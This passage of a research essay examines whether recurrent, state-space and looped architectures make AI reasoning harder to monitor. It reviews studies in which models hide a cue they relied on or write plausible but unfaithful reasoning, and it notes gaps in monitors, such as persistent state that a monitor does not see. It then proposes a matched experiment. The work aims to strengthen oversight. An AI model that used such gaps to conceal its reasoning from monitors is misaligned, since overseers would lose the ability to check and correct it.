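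Recurrent models can still pose risks. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3, a large model with a form of delta-rule layer, somewhat concerning because it has more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. They would be more concerned if it had reached the same depth by stacking more layers. Their measure counts operations in series without accounting for how much thinking they could support, which is a known flaw. For example, repeatedly normalizing just 16 numbers at a time adds 12,200 to the measured depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The computation along a recurrent state is also simple compared with a pass through whole layers, so depth alone may overstate what a linear recurrence can do.

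Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, a system with long-term memory that stores activations and feeds them into later sessions has greater opaque serial depth, because each session can build on unreadable results from the last. They also discuss a more lenient version that would permit very slow loops, such as one step per day. Saving a Mamba state hardly changes the depth if each layer gets back its own state, because the new session is then mathematically a continuation of the old text. However, a monitor may see only the new session while the model also acts on the old one, and low opaque serial depth does not protect against that.

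It also does not guarantee an honest chain of thought. A model may write plausible steps and leave out what determined its answer. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as readable even if training has made it garbled. They present depth, which developers can calculate before they train a model, as a complement to direct tests of monitoring.

### What researchers have measured

The one reasonably matched comparison of probing is by Paulo and colleagues, whose probes for unexpressed knowledge did about as well on Mamba-2.8b as on a similar transformer. The probes read the residual stream, so the results provide little evidence about information held in the recurrent state. No known study compares how well monitors can follow the reasoning of matched recurrent and attention models.

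The closest work on monitoring is about looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. Interest in them grew after OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was much less monitorable than that of earlier models. Some observers suspected that the model was looped, but the cause remains unclear. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave models questions that included a cue, such as a user's guess at the answer. They then checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had relied on the cue.

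Doubling the number of loops from 4 to 8 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model lowered the monitoring score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8% when the prompt told the model to hide the cue. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but were fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary transformers of similar size or depth. These results don't transfer directly to state-space models, because a loop repeats whole layers at one token, while a state-space model's recurrence runs from one token to the next.

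Research on latent reasoning provides a better template for a test. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares versions of one 1-billion-parameter model trained to reason in text, reason in latent states or answer without reasoning. Monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the answer. A probe on the answer's activations was the best monitor overall, including for latent reasoning. On maths problems, reading the written reasoning worked about as well, because the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and 4% of other cases.

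Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well monitoring works depends more on the task and on access to internals than on whether the reasoning is written. However, when they tested the probe on a new question-answering dataset, its score fell to 0.76 for written reasoning and to 0.74 and 0.53 for the two latent methods, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Reading a latent state can also create false confidence. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced a pattern in Coconut that looks like a search through several paths. The pattern also appeared in a control model that used learned filler tokens in place of recurrent feedback. Removing Coconut's latent steps lowered accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the search task, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. Finding a readable pattern therefore doesn't establish that the model uses it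 or that recurrence produced it.

### A matched test

A useful experiment would compare a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid of the same size, trained on the same data, on tasks they perform about equally well. Converting one trained transformer into several versions, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did for hybrids, would take less compute. Each prompt would contain a hint, then a variable amount of other text, then a question. Researchers could use fine-tuning to adjust how often each model follows hints, as Ferreira and colleagues did, so that a model doesn't look easier to monitor just because it follows them more often.

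The test should measure the three abilities separately:

- For reading, probes would try to detect the hint from the residual stream at each token, and from the recurrent state or KV cache just before the question. All probes should have the same number of training examples.
- For prediction, the monitor would use the stored information to say whether the hint will change the model's answer, before the model has seen the question.
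- For intervention, researchers would remove the hint's contribution from the state or cache. The answer should return to what it was without the hint, and answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

Some monitors should get the complete log and others only the final state, because a fixed-size state could be easy to investigate with the log and nearly impossible without it. The test should also include prompts that tell the model to conceal the hint, unfamiliar types of questions, and untrained models as a control for patterns that appear without learning.

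If residual-stream probes did equally well on all three models, replacing attention with recurrence would barely weaken a monitor that checks every token. If their accuracy fell only in the recurrent model as the hint moved further back, but probes of the state still detected the hint, monitors would also need access to the state. AI companies that train several architectures before choosing one could run this comparison most easily. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks them to share such evidence.
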